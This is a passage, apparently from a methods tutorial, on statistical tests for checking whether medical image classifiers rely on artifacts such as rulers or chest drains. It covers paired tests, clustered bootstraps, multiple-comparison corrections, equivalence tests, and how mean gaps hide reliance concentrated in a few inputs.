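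The exact test is too conservative because a handful of tosses can produce only a few different p-values. The mid-p version is a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed count, here $8/256 = 0.031$, from the two-sided p-value, which gives 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5% level, the rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, while the chi-squared formula did in 29% of scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

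They advise against reporting the exact test or the version of the formula with a "continuity correction", which behaves much like the exact test. Both are still common. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction for 25 or more. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples. The choice makes no difference in the skin example, but it can with a dozen discordant pairs.

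### What McNemar's test misses

McNemar's test detects only a net change in predictions. If 60 predictions flipped in each direction, the statistic would be 0 and the p-value 1, although 120 predictions changed. There is also no point in testing whether the gross flip rate is above zero. The classifier is deterministic, so a single flip proves that the rate is above zero.

The gross flip rate is best compared with the flip rate from an irrelevant edit to the same images, such as adding a patch of plain skin. Suppose the ruler flips 156 predictions, the patch flips 40, and 25 images flip under both. Then 131 images flip only with the ruler and 15 only with the patch. McNemar's test on these two counts gives a statistic of $116^2/146 = 92.2$, strong evidence that the ruler changes more predictions than editing alone.

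With more than two classes, the Stuart–Maxwell test, which Alan Stuart published in 1955 and A. E. Maxwell discussed in 1970, checks whether the classifier predicts every class equally often on both copies. Let the vector $d$ hold the change in the number of predictions of each class, leaving out one class because the changes add up to zero. The statistic is

$$d^{\top} S^{-1} d$$

where $S$ is the estimated covariance matrix of $d$ under the null hypothesis. Its diagonal entry for a class is the number of images that entered or left the class, and its entry for two classes is minus the number that moved between them. Large values are significant by comparison with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom for $K$ classes. With two classes, this is McNemar's test.

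The Stuart–Maxwell test also does not detect flips that cancel out. If 40 predictions changed from mole to keratosis, 40 from keratosis to melanoma and 40 from melanoma to mole, the class totals would stay the same and the statistic would be 0. Bowker's test of symmetry (1948) would detect this because it compares each pair of classes separately. If the attacked class is known in advance, it is simpler to merge all the other classes into one and use McNemar's test.

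### Tests for continuous gaps

Comparing only a classifier's decisions discards most of the information in its outputs. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which compares methods for confidence intervals, makes the related point that accuracy-like measures give only one bit per patient and so need larger test sets. The paired difference in log-odds gives a number for every image, including the many whose decision doesn't change.

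Suppose a ruler changes the log-odds of malignancy of eight images by 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 1.9, −0.3, 0.6, 1.4 and −0.1. The mean gap is 0.75. Four common methods give these results:

| Method | Quantity | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Mean gap | Sample means vary roughly normally | p = 0.024 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Typical gap, from ranks | Gaps are symmetric around their centre | p = 0.039 |
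| Sign-flip permutation test | Mean gap | Under the null, either sign of each gap is equally likely | p = 0.031 |
| Paired bootstrap | Any statistic, here the mean | The images represent the population | 95% interval about 0.3 to 1.2 |

All four also assume that the images are independent.

The paired t-test divides the mean gap by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Here the ratio is $0.75/0.26 = 2.86$, and the p-value comes from Student's t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The gaps need to be roughly normal only in small samples. With several hundred images, the mean gap is close to normally distributed unless a few gaps are enormous.

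Wilcoxon's signed-rank test (1945) ranks the gaps by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the two negative gaps are the two smallest, so the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. Only 5 of the 256 possible sign patterns give a sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 5/256 = 0.039. Using ranks limits the influence of extreme gaps, but the result then concerns the median of the averages of all pairs of gaps, not the mean gap. If 90 images shift by −0.1 and 10 by +3, the mean shift is +0.21 and significantly positive by a t-test, but Wilcoxon's test gives a significant negative shift.

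The sign-flip test, which goes back to R. A. Fisher's work in the 1930s, recalculates the mean for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Of the 256 patterns here, 8 give a mean at least as far from 0 as 0.75. With more than about 20 images, researchers usually draw several thousand patterns at random instead.

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. It draws $n$ images from the test set with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all, calculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Each draw must keep the versions of an image with and without the artifact together. The bootstrap also works for ratios, such as the mean shift divided by the spread of the log-odds, provided the numerator and denominator come from the same draw, as *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived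 Prompts* (2026) does for medical image segmentation. With very few images, the interval is too narrow. For the eight gaps above, the t-test's interval runs from 0.13 to 1.37.

With 10,000 images, even a shift of 0.03 caused by slight blurring from the edit will be statistically significant. As with flips, it is better to subtract each image's gap under an irrelevant edit from its gap under the ruler edit, and test the differences.

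### Several images of one patient

Photographs of one patient share the same skin, camera and lighting, so a classifier that responds strongly to a ruler in one of them will probably do so in the others. If every patient contributes $m$ images, and the gaps within a patient have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean gap is larger than for independent images by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

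If a test set has 1,000 images, four per patient, and the score gaps (with the artifact minus without) of images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. The images then give as much information as 1,000 / 2.5 = 400 independent ones. The calculation uses the correlation between gaps, not between scores, because pairing has already removed whatever raises or lowers all of a patient's scores equally on both copies.

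Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated much larger clusters, with 100 to 300 observations each and strong correlation. When all pairs of observations in a cluster were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. They also used recordings of 25 people to test whether the F1 score of a human movement classifier, estimated at 0.774, exceeded a benchmark of 0.755. Treating all the recordings as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Clustering the recordings by person gave a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18.

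The clustered bootstrap solves this by resampling patients:

1. Draw as many patients as there are in the test set, with replacement.
2. Keep every image of each drawn patient, twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the mean gap over all these images.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

For draw $b$, with $P_b$ the drawn patients and $I(j)$ the images of patient $j$, the mean gap is

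$$\overline{\Delta}^{(b)} = \frac{\sum_{j\in P_b}\sum_{i\in I(j)}\Delta_i}{\sum_{j\in P_b}|I(j)|}$$

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses this formula to compare two ways of editing X-rays on the same requests. One method succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often than the other, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8 points. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) applies the same procedure to a single model's accuracy on patient records.

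Averaging the gaps within each patient and running an ordinary t-test on the averages also removes the dependence. But this measures a slightly different quantity, because a patient with ten photographs then counts as much as a patient with one. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) makes this distinction for heart scans, where 50 patients supplied 977 slices.

McNemar's test also assumes that pairs of predictions are independent, so it needs adjusting when patients contribute several images. For each patient, researchers can count the images whose prediction changed to malignant, subtract those whose prediction changed to benign, and randomly flip the signs of these patient totals to get a p-value. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents, used this method with tasks in place of patients, comparing two agents on 60 tasks with three runs each. One agent alone succeeded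 in 21 runs and the other alone in 15. McNemar's test on the separate runs would give a p-value of 0.32, while flipping the signs of the task totals gave 0.52.

### The same few rulers in every image

Researchers often cut out a few rulers, called exemplars, and paste them into every test image. Exemplars can differ in their effect. Winkler and colleagues tested six scale bar designs, and only four caused the large drop in correct benign diagnoses. A test that accounts only for variation across images supports a conclusion about the rulers used, but a hospital with different rulers needs a conclusion about rulers in general.

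The gap for image $i$ and exemplar $j$ can be written as

$$\Delta_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap over all images and all rulers, $a_i$ is how much more image $i$ responds than average, $b_j$ is how much stronger ruler $j$ is than average, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder for that combination. If these vary with standard deviations $\sigma_a$, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, and $n$ images each receive all $m$ rulers, the variance of the mean gap is

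$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

More images shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone. For $\sigma_a = 1$ and $\sigma_b = \sigma_e = 0.5$, the standard errors are:

| Images | Rulers | Standard error, ignoring ruler differences | Standard error for rulers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.103 | 0.270 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
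| 100 | 20 | 0.101 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.112 |

With four rulers, increasing the number of images from 100 to 10,000 barely improves the estimate, although the ordinary analysis makes it look ten times as precise. Adding 16 rulers instead improves the estimate far more.

Psychologists know this problem from experiments in which many people respond to the same few words or faces. Herbert Clark described it for language research in 1973. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) proposed the model above, with crossed random effects for people and stimuli, as a general solution. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) simulated brain-imaging experiments in which stimuli varied moderately. Allowing for that variation lowered the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 people and 64 stimuli, and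 by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. In the paired test, images correspond to people and rulers to stimuli, so the problem is worst with many images and few rulers.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that in such designs the chance of detecting a real effect levels off below 100%, however many people take part. If the average ruler adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the example above, the standard error with four rulers is at least 0.25, so a correct test would miss the effect about half the time or more. A whole field can also be misled when its studies share the same stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes research on "risky shift" in group decisions, almost all of which used one set of stimuli that later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

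The best remedy is to paste a different ruler into every image before running the paired test. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary model is correct if every participant sees a unique set of stimuli, and the same reasoning applies here. With only four rulers, one can average the gaps for each ruler and run a t-test on the four averages. If these are 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.7, the mean is 1.5 and the 95% interval is 0.75 to 2.25. This interval leaves out the uncertainty from the images, which is small if there are many images.

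With more exemplars, standard software can fit the crossed model. In the R package lme4, the formula is `gap ~ 1 + (1|patient) + (1|image) + (1|ruler)`, which estimates the average gap and a separate variance for each source. A logistic version of the model handles flips. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, uses similar mixed models, which also show how much each source contributes to the variation. The report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions, and finds that the two need different estimates of uncertainty.

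The fitted variances are worth checking before relying on the interval. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the simulated data had clusters. Four rulers are too few to estimate $\sigma_b$ well, and an estimate of zero would bring back the misleadingly small standard error. A bootstrap that resamples both patients and rulers has the same weakness, because drawing four rulers from four with replacement gives only 35 different combinations.

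### Many doses, classes and artifacts

An audit of three artifacts at five opacities, with separate results for eight classes, involves 120 tests. If no artifact had any effect, about six of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one comparison was significant in 19% of the simulations without correction and in 4% with it. Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection against false positives and finds more real effects. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For four artifacts with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, the limits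 are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four are significant. With Bonferroni's correction, only the first two are.

For a broad search over hundreds of candidate artifacts, the Benjamini–Hochberg method (1995) may be a better choice. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of the chance of any false finding. Either method works only if it covers every test that was run. The *evalci* library (2026) corrects across all comparisons so that users cannot restrict the correction to the ones they choose to report.

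Tests at neighbouring doses are highly correlated, because an image that shifts at 60% opacity usually shifts at 80% too. This makes Bonferroni's correction stricter than necessary. A sign-flip test can account for the correlation. For each random pattern of flips, one reverses the signs of a selected image's gaps at all doses together, calculates the t-statistic at every dose and records the largest absolute value. An observed statistic is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the audit concerns only one dose, such as the usual size of ruler in the clinic, naming that dose beforehand removes the need for a correction.

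### Showing that a correction worked

After a developer retrains a classifier to ignore rulers, a non-significant gap does not show that the classifier has stopped relying on them, because a small test set can produce the same result. For example, a mean gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.1. These data are as compatible with a gap of 1 as with no gap.

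An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. The developer first states a margin, the largest gap that would be harmless, for example 0.2 in log-odds in either direction. The null hypothesis is now that the true gap lies outside the margin. Donald Schuirmann's procedure of 1987 runs two one-sided tests, one against −0.2 and one against +0.2, and both must be significant. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The table shows one mean gap with three standard errors:

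| Mean gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0 at 5%? | Equivalent to 0 within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.031 to 0.129 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.162 | No | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.084 to 0.244 | No | No |

In the first row, the classifier still responds to rulers, but too little to matter by the stated standard. In the last row, there are too few data to draw a conclusion.

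The developer has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results and base it on how the classifier is used, for instance on the smallest shift that would change a noticeable number of biopsies. Narrower margins require more images. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 and the true mean gap is 0, about 210 independent images give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.2, and about 860 give the same chance for 0.1. Showing that the mean gap is within the margin doesn't rule out large shifts on a few images.

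A correction should also not make the classifier much worse on clean images, and a one-sided version of the test is enough to check this. Hong and colleagues, who call it a noninferiority test, compared a small model with a larger one and allowed a loss of 0.036 in F1. The estimated loss was 0.072 and could have been as large as 0.093, so the small model failed.

For flips, a developer may find none at all after the correction. If a fraction $p$ of all images would flip, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of

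$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised as the "rule of three" in 1983. After 0 flips in 300 images, the true rate could still be about 1%. If the 300 images came from 60 patients, and a patient's images always flipped together, the bound would be 4.9%. It also holds only for the rulers in the test.

### Comparing the gaps before and after

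It is tempting to say that a correction worked because the gap was significant before it and not after. Suppose the mean gap falls from 0.60 to 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.25. The p-values are 0.016 and 0.07, but the change is only 0.15. The right test uses the change in each image's gap,

$$D_i = \Delta_i^{\text{before}} - \Delta_i^{\text{after}}$$

and applies any of the methods for continuous gaps to the $D_i$. If the gaps before and after have a correlation of 0.5 across images, the standard error of the mean of $D_i$ is also 0.25, and the p-value is 0.55. Both models need the same images and the same pasted rulers, and if the correction changed the scale of the log-odds, both sets of gaps need rescaling first.

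McNemar's test does the same for flips. Suppose adding the ruler changed the prediction to malignant for 150 of the 1,000 skin images before the correction and 40 after it, and 30 images flipped both times. Then 120 images flipped only before the correction and 10 only after it, and the statistic is $110^2/130 = 93.1$. The comparison is biased if the developer picked the images because they had flipped before the correction, since some of them were close to the decision threshold and almost any retraining would stop some of those from flipping.

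These tests compare two particular trained models, so a claim that a correction method works in general must also account for differences between training runs. Xing and colleagues lowered the rate at which X-ray predictions changed with the view from 0.593 to 0.115 at the strongest bias. Even if the two sets of changed predictions overlapped as little as possible, McNemar's statistic would be about 32 for every 100 test images. The choice of test images therefore adds far less uncertainty than the variation between the five folds, across which the untreated rate had a standard deviation of 0.197.

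A fall of 0.478 is large even by that standard, but a two-sided sign-flip test on five folds can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. Five differences have only 32 sign patterns, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, even if the correction helped in every fold. The folds also share most of their training images, so they are not fully independent. More training runs on separately sampled data would give better evidence than more test X-rays.

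## How an average hides strong reliance in a few inputs

A significant mean gap shows that an artifact shifts predictions on average. The same mean can come from a small shift in every image or a large shift in a few, and the large shifts can do more harm. A paired test measures the gap for each image, so examining the individual gaps can distinguish the two cases.

### Two classifiers with the same mean shift

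Two hypothetical skin classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 photographs of benign lesions. Adding a ruler raises the first model's log-odds of malignancy by 0.4 for every photograph. It raises the second model's log-odds by 4.0 for 100 photographs and leaves the other 900 unchanged. The mean increase is 0.4 for both models.

In the concentrated model, the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the standard error of the mean is $1.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.04. The mean is more than ten standard errors above 0, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.47. But no photograph has a gap inside that interval, and the median gap is 0.

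A photograph that starts at log-odds of −3 has a predicted probability of malignancy of 0.05. Adding the ruler raises this to 0.07 in the even model, and to 0.73 in the concentrated model if the photograph is one of the affected 100.

The two models also flip different photographs. Suppose that in both models the log-odds without a ruler are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, that the threshold is 0, and that the ruler affects a random tenth of the photographs in the concentrated model. The even model flips only the 19 or so photographs that start between −0.4 and 0, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.40. The concentrated model flips about 72, some of which start at a probability of only 0.02. A doctor might have double-checked the 19 anyway, but would have had no reason to worry about most of the 72.

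A small test set can miss reliance concentrated in a few inputs. If the ruler affects the classifier's predictions on 1% of photographs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those photographs.

### How reliance becomes concentrated

The network may give the artifact weight only when the lesion is ambiguous. Suppose the ruler adds $4e^{-\ell^2}$ to the log-odds, where $\ell$ is the log-odds without the ruler. A photograph at 0 then shifts by 4, one at −1 by about 1.5 and one at −3 by almost nothing. The mean shift over the 1,000 photographs above would be 0.33, even though the shift is much larger for difficult lesions.

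Also, the artifact may affect predictions only when a second feature is present. If a tenth of the photographs had surgical ink, and a ruler affected predictions only in those, the result could be exactly the concentrated model. Similarly, in the experiments by Janizek and colleagues, when the prompt included example cases, coloured dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy only on dark skin.

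Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in an average. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening* (2026), a study of sleep apnoea screening, tested its system on 642 people, then again with shuffled images and with blurred ones. Accuracy and sensitivity changed little, but each edit flipped the prediction for 63 people, almost 10%. The number of flips that corrected a wrong answer must therefore have been nearly the same as the number that made a right answer wrong.

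If researchers measure gaps in probability, saturation can hide even more of the large shifts.

### Sorting the gaps

The most direct remedy is to sort the gaps and plot them all. Economists use a similar method for estimated effects. *The Sorted Effects Method* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo, 2015) proposes reporting an effect's percentiles as well as its average, and comparing the most and least affected people. In its study of the gender wage gap, the most adversely affected women tended to be married, have no college degree, work in sales and have many years of potential work experience. The R package *SortedEffects* (2019) carries out both steps.

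Chernozhukov and his co-authors need confidence bands around the sorted curve because they estimate every effect from a statistical model. A paired test measures each gap directly, so its sorted curve is exact for the test images and edits used.

A few numbers can summarise the curve. Let $\Delta_{(1)} \geq \Delta_{(2)} \geq \dots \geq \Delta_{(n)}$ be the gaps from largest to smallest. The mean of the worst share $\alpha$, for example the worst 5%, is

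$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_{(i)}, \qquad k = \lceil \alpha n \rceil$$

where "worst" means pushed furthest towards the attacked class. The share of the total shift that the top 10% of inputs carry is

$$C_{0.1} = \frac{\sum_{i \leq 0.1n}|\Delta|_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta|_{(i)}}$$

with the absolute gaps sorted in the same way. Signed gaps would not work here, because their total can be close to 0.

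| Measure | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Median gap | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0.4 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Share of the shift from the top 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Predictions that turn malignant | 19 | 72 |

A single quantile can miss strong reliance in a few inputs. In the concentrated model, 900 of the 1,000 gaps are 0, so the 90th percentile is 0, while the 95th is 4.0. Plotting $T_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ avoids guessing where the tail begins. For this model, $T_\alpha$ stays at 4.0 up to 10%, then falls to 2.0 at 20%, 0.8 at 50% and 0.4 at 100%, where it equals the ordinary mean.

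In finance, the mean of the worst share is called the conditional value at risk. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) applies it to the effects of treatments and policies, where researchers can only bound it. Researchers can calculate it directly from paired gaps.

The measure also limits the mean gap in any subgroup containing at least 5% of the test images, which cannot exceed $T_{0.05}$. More generally, *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that the average effect on the worst-affected share of a population equals the worst average effect in any subgroup of that size. The limit holds even for subgroups that nobody has thought of, because the average of any 50 gaps out of 1,000 cannot exceed the average of the 50 largest. If $T_{0.05}$ is 0.3, an auditor can rule out a mean gap above 0.3 in any subgroup that large, at least for these images and rulers.

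Decisions are too coarse for this measure. If each image scores 1 when its prediction turned malignant and 0 when it stayed the same, the worst 5% average 1 whenever at least 5% of predictions flipped. In the skin example, 15% turned malignant. It is more useful to measure the share of images that the artifact harms. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, call this the fraction negatively affected, and show that a treatment with a positive average effect within a subgroup can still harm many people in it. The ruler in the skin example raises accuracy on malignant images by 14 points, but it also makes the classifier miss 2 of the 200 melanomas, both of which it had caught without the ruler.

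The concentration share $C_{0.1}$ needs a baseline. It would be 10% if all gaps were the same size, but even an irrelevant edit produces some gaps larger than others. If those gaps are normally distributed around 0, the largest 10% by size account for about 26% of the total. An auditor should therefore compute the same share for a patch of plain skin. Tail measures also depend on few images. The worst 5% of 130 lesions is 7 lesions, so a bootstrap interval that resamples patients will usually be wide.

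### Individual curves and the averaged curve

When the amount of the artifact varies, each input has a curve of predictions instead of a single difference. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one line per input to show how the model's prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The older partial dependence plot shows only the average of these lines.

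Lines that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract from each line its value at a chosen starting point. If the feature is the artifact's dose and the starting point is 0, each input's centred line shows its paired gap at each dose, and the average of these lines shows the mean gap. All 1,000 centred lines would coincide for the even model, while for the concentrated model 100 would rise to 4.0 and 900 would stay at 0.

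Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points to show how the average can mislead. The outcome fell by 5 per unit of one variable if a second variable was negative, and rose by 5 per unit otherwise. For a model trained on these points, the averaged curve was nearly flat, as if the first variable had no effect, but the lines for individual points formed two groups sloping in opposite directions.

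Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in a clinical trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They trained a model to predict patients' depression scores after 15 weeks from their characteristics, then switched the treatment in the model's input. This is a paired test with the treatment in place of the artifact. The switch barely changed the average prediction, but it changed predictions for individual patients by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried ones with the drug.

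Their diabetes example is closer to the concentrated model. They trained a model on 332 members of the Pima people and varied the thickness of the skin fold on the upper arm, a rough sign of obesity. In the averaged curve, the log-odds of diabetes rose with thickness. The individual lines were flat for many people with thick skin folds, but rose far more than the average for others with similar folds. The highest lines mostly belonged to younger people, whose data did not include such thick folds, so the model was extrapolating. Marking the observed value on each line makes the extrapolation visible. The equivalent in an artifact audit is to mark the range of sizes and opacities found in real photographs.

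An averaged curve can also have a shape that no individual curve has. Suppose the gap for each affected photograph jumps from 0 to 4.0 at a different ruler opacity, and these opacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The averaged curve is then a straight line from 0 to 0.4, which suggests a gradual response to the ruler even though the gap for each affected photograph changes abruptly.

*VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions in models, notes that with many inputs, the individual curves overlap and can hide the interesting ones. Drawing a random tenth of the curves doesn't help if only 1% of the inputs respond. A better plot for an audit shows the average, a few percentiles at each dose, and separate curves for the inputs with the largest gaps.

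Goldstein and colleagues distinguish two reasons to study such differences. An analyst who wants to know whether patients really respond differently has to rule out that the differences come from the model fitting noise. The paper proposes testing this with a line-up, in which a viewer tries to pick the real plot out of 20, the other 19 of which come from data simulated without any interaction. Auditing a classifier is easier, because differences in how its predictions change matter whatever their origin. But the edit can also create differences, and a line-up could test for this by hiding the ruler's plot among 19 plots of irrelevant edits.

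### What the affected inputs have in common

Plotting each gap against the log-odds without the artifact shows which inputs the artifact affects and helps distinguish between some of the explanations. A flat band means that the artifact has the same weight everywhere, and a hump around 0 suggests that it matters mostly when the classifier is otherwise undecided. If a separate group of points lies far above the rest, the artifact's effect probably depends on some other feature.

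When the artifact-absent copy is itself an edited image, editing noise can make the gap seem to depend on the clean score. Suppose editing disturbs the log-odds of both copies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the undisturbed log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5. The gap will then fall by about 0.1 for each unit increase in clean log-odds, even if the artifact has the same weight in every image, because images whose clean score happens to come out too low show gaps that are too large. Plotting the gap against the average of the two log-odds removes this slope.

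If the auditor has records of skin tone, hospital or camera, the next plot is the mean gap in each subgroup. The overall mean is the average of these, weighted by size:

$$\overline{\Delta} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\overline{\Delta}_g$$

A subgroup with a tenth of the images and a mean gap of 4.0 adds only 0.4 to the overall mean. Often nobody has recorded the feature that defines the subgroup. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse than its overall results suggest.

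Their main example is a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He then labelled the drains in the test set.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
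| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All cases | 0.87 | |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall AUC mostly describes patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier was much worse at finding the untreated patients, who are in danger. The comparison is not paired, so part of the difference may arise because patients who need a drain have larger collapses that are easier to see. The paired results of Weng and Pegios support a role for the drain itself. In their fully biased classifier, the average fall of only 0.04 on removing a drain could come from a fall of 0.4 in a tenth of the X-rays and no change in the rest.

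Hidden subgroups can also occur without an artifact. A hip fracture model in the same paper found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses. A tie-breaking artifact would probably cause most of its errors on cases like these.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subsets. Experts can label every subset in advance, but they may omit the one that matters. They can look through the errors, which depends on someone noticing a pattern. An algorithm can group the images by the features in the network's last layers and look for groups with many errors. This grouping worked well in the pneumothorax data, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. In a collection of bone X-rays, it barely separated the known subsets.

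*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures in medical imaging that concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets, which the available records often do not capture. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that grouping images by a network's internal features may miss such subsets, because training encourages the network to discard irrelevant variation, which may include the feature that defines the subset. This objection is weaker for an artifact that the model uses, since the network has to represent the artifact somewhere for it to affect the output. Delzer and Bender report that automatic grouping by heatmaps worked poorly when the affected subset was very small.

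An auditor can also sort images by their paired gap and compare the top 5% with the bottom half. This requires neither records nor errors, and it can find a subset in which the artifact has a large effect but has not yet caused a mistake.

### Fireboats without water jets

Correcting a classifier can also show where it relied on an artifact. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats. Fireboats in ImageNet often spray a jet of water. For training, the researchers kept only fireboats in which a detector found a jet and lifeboats in which it found none, so the jet perfectly predicted the label in the remaining 1,406 images. They did not filter the 520 validation and test images, which still included fireboats without a jet. They then retrained the classifier on generated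 images in which the jet was added or removed but the label stayed the same.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Without a water jet | 93.4% | 98.1% |
| With a water jet | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Average over the four combinations of boat and jet | 95.5% | 98.1% |

Nearly all of the gain is on images without a jet, where the error rate fell from 6.6% to 1.9%. The half-point gain on images with a jet is at most two or three images. The initial 93.4% accuracy on images without a jet probably also averages over unequal groups, because a classifier that treats a missing jet as evidence for a lifeboat would still get the lifeboats right and make its errors on the fireboats. These are accuracies for subgroups of real images, so they show where the harm is but not how much the prediction shifts for any one image.

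*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a paired test of whether adding a small patch to an image changes a model's prediction. The model was trained on data in which the patch was misleading, then tested on 9,000 images from a ten-class dataset, covering every class except cars. The patch changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The patch could produce about the same rate by flipping a third of the predictions in each of the nine classes, or by flipping every prediction in three classes and none in the other six. Publishing the flip rate for each class would distinguish these cases.

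*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks more closely at individual inputs, using classifiers that take an image and a text. It measures how much each prediction depends on the image and how much on the text, and flags predictions whose balance is unusual compared with a reference set. On chest X-rays with reports, text dominated 71.7% of the predictions without a shortcut. With a hospital marker planted in the image, the image dominated 77.7%. The method flagged every case in which the model followed a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with a shortcut in the text, with no false alarms. However, the test used at most 15 inputs per group, and a method with a true false-alarm rate of 18% could still produce none in 15 inputs.

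### Why the worst cases look worse than they are

An auditor who sorts images by gap and examines the top 5% selects them partly by chance. Each measured gap combines the artifact's effect on that image with a disturbance from the particular edit, such as an unlucky position or a hard edge. Images reach the top because one or both are large, so the top gaps overstate the artifact's effect on average.

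Suppose the artifact's effects on 1,000 images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, all normally distributed. The 50 images with the largest measured gaps will have an average gap of about 2.8. If the auditor pastes a new ruler in a new place into those 50 images, their average will fall to about 1.0, even though the model has not changed.

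The expected effect for an image with measured gap $\Delta_i$ is

$$\mu + r\,(\Delta_i - \mu), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

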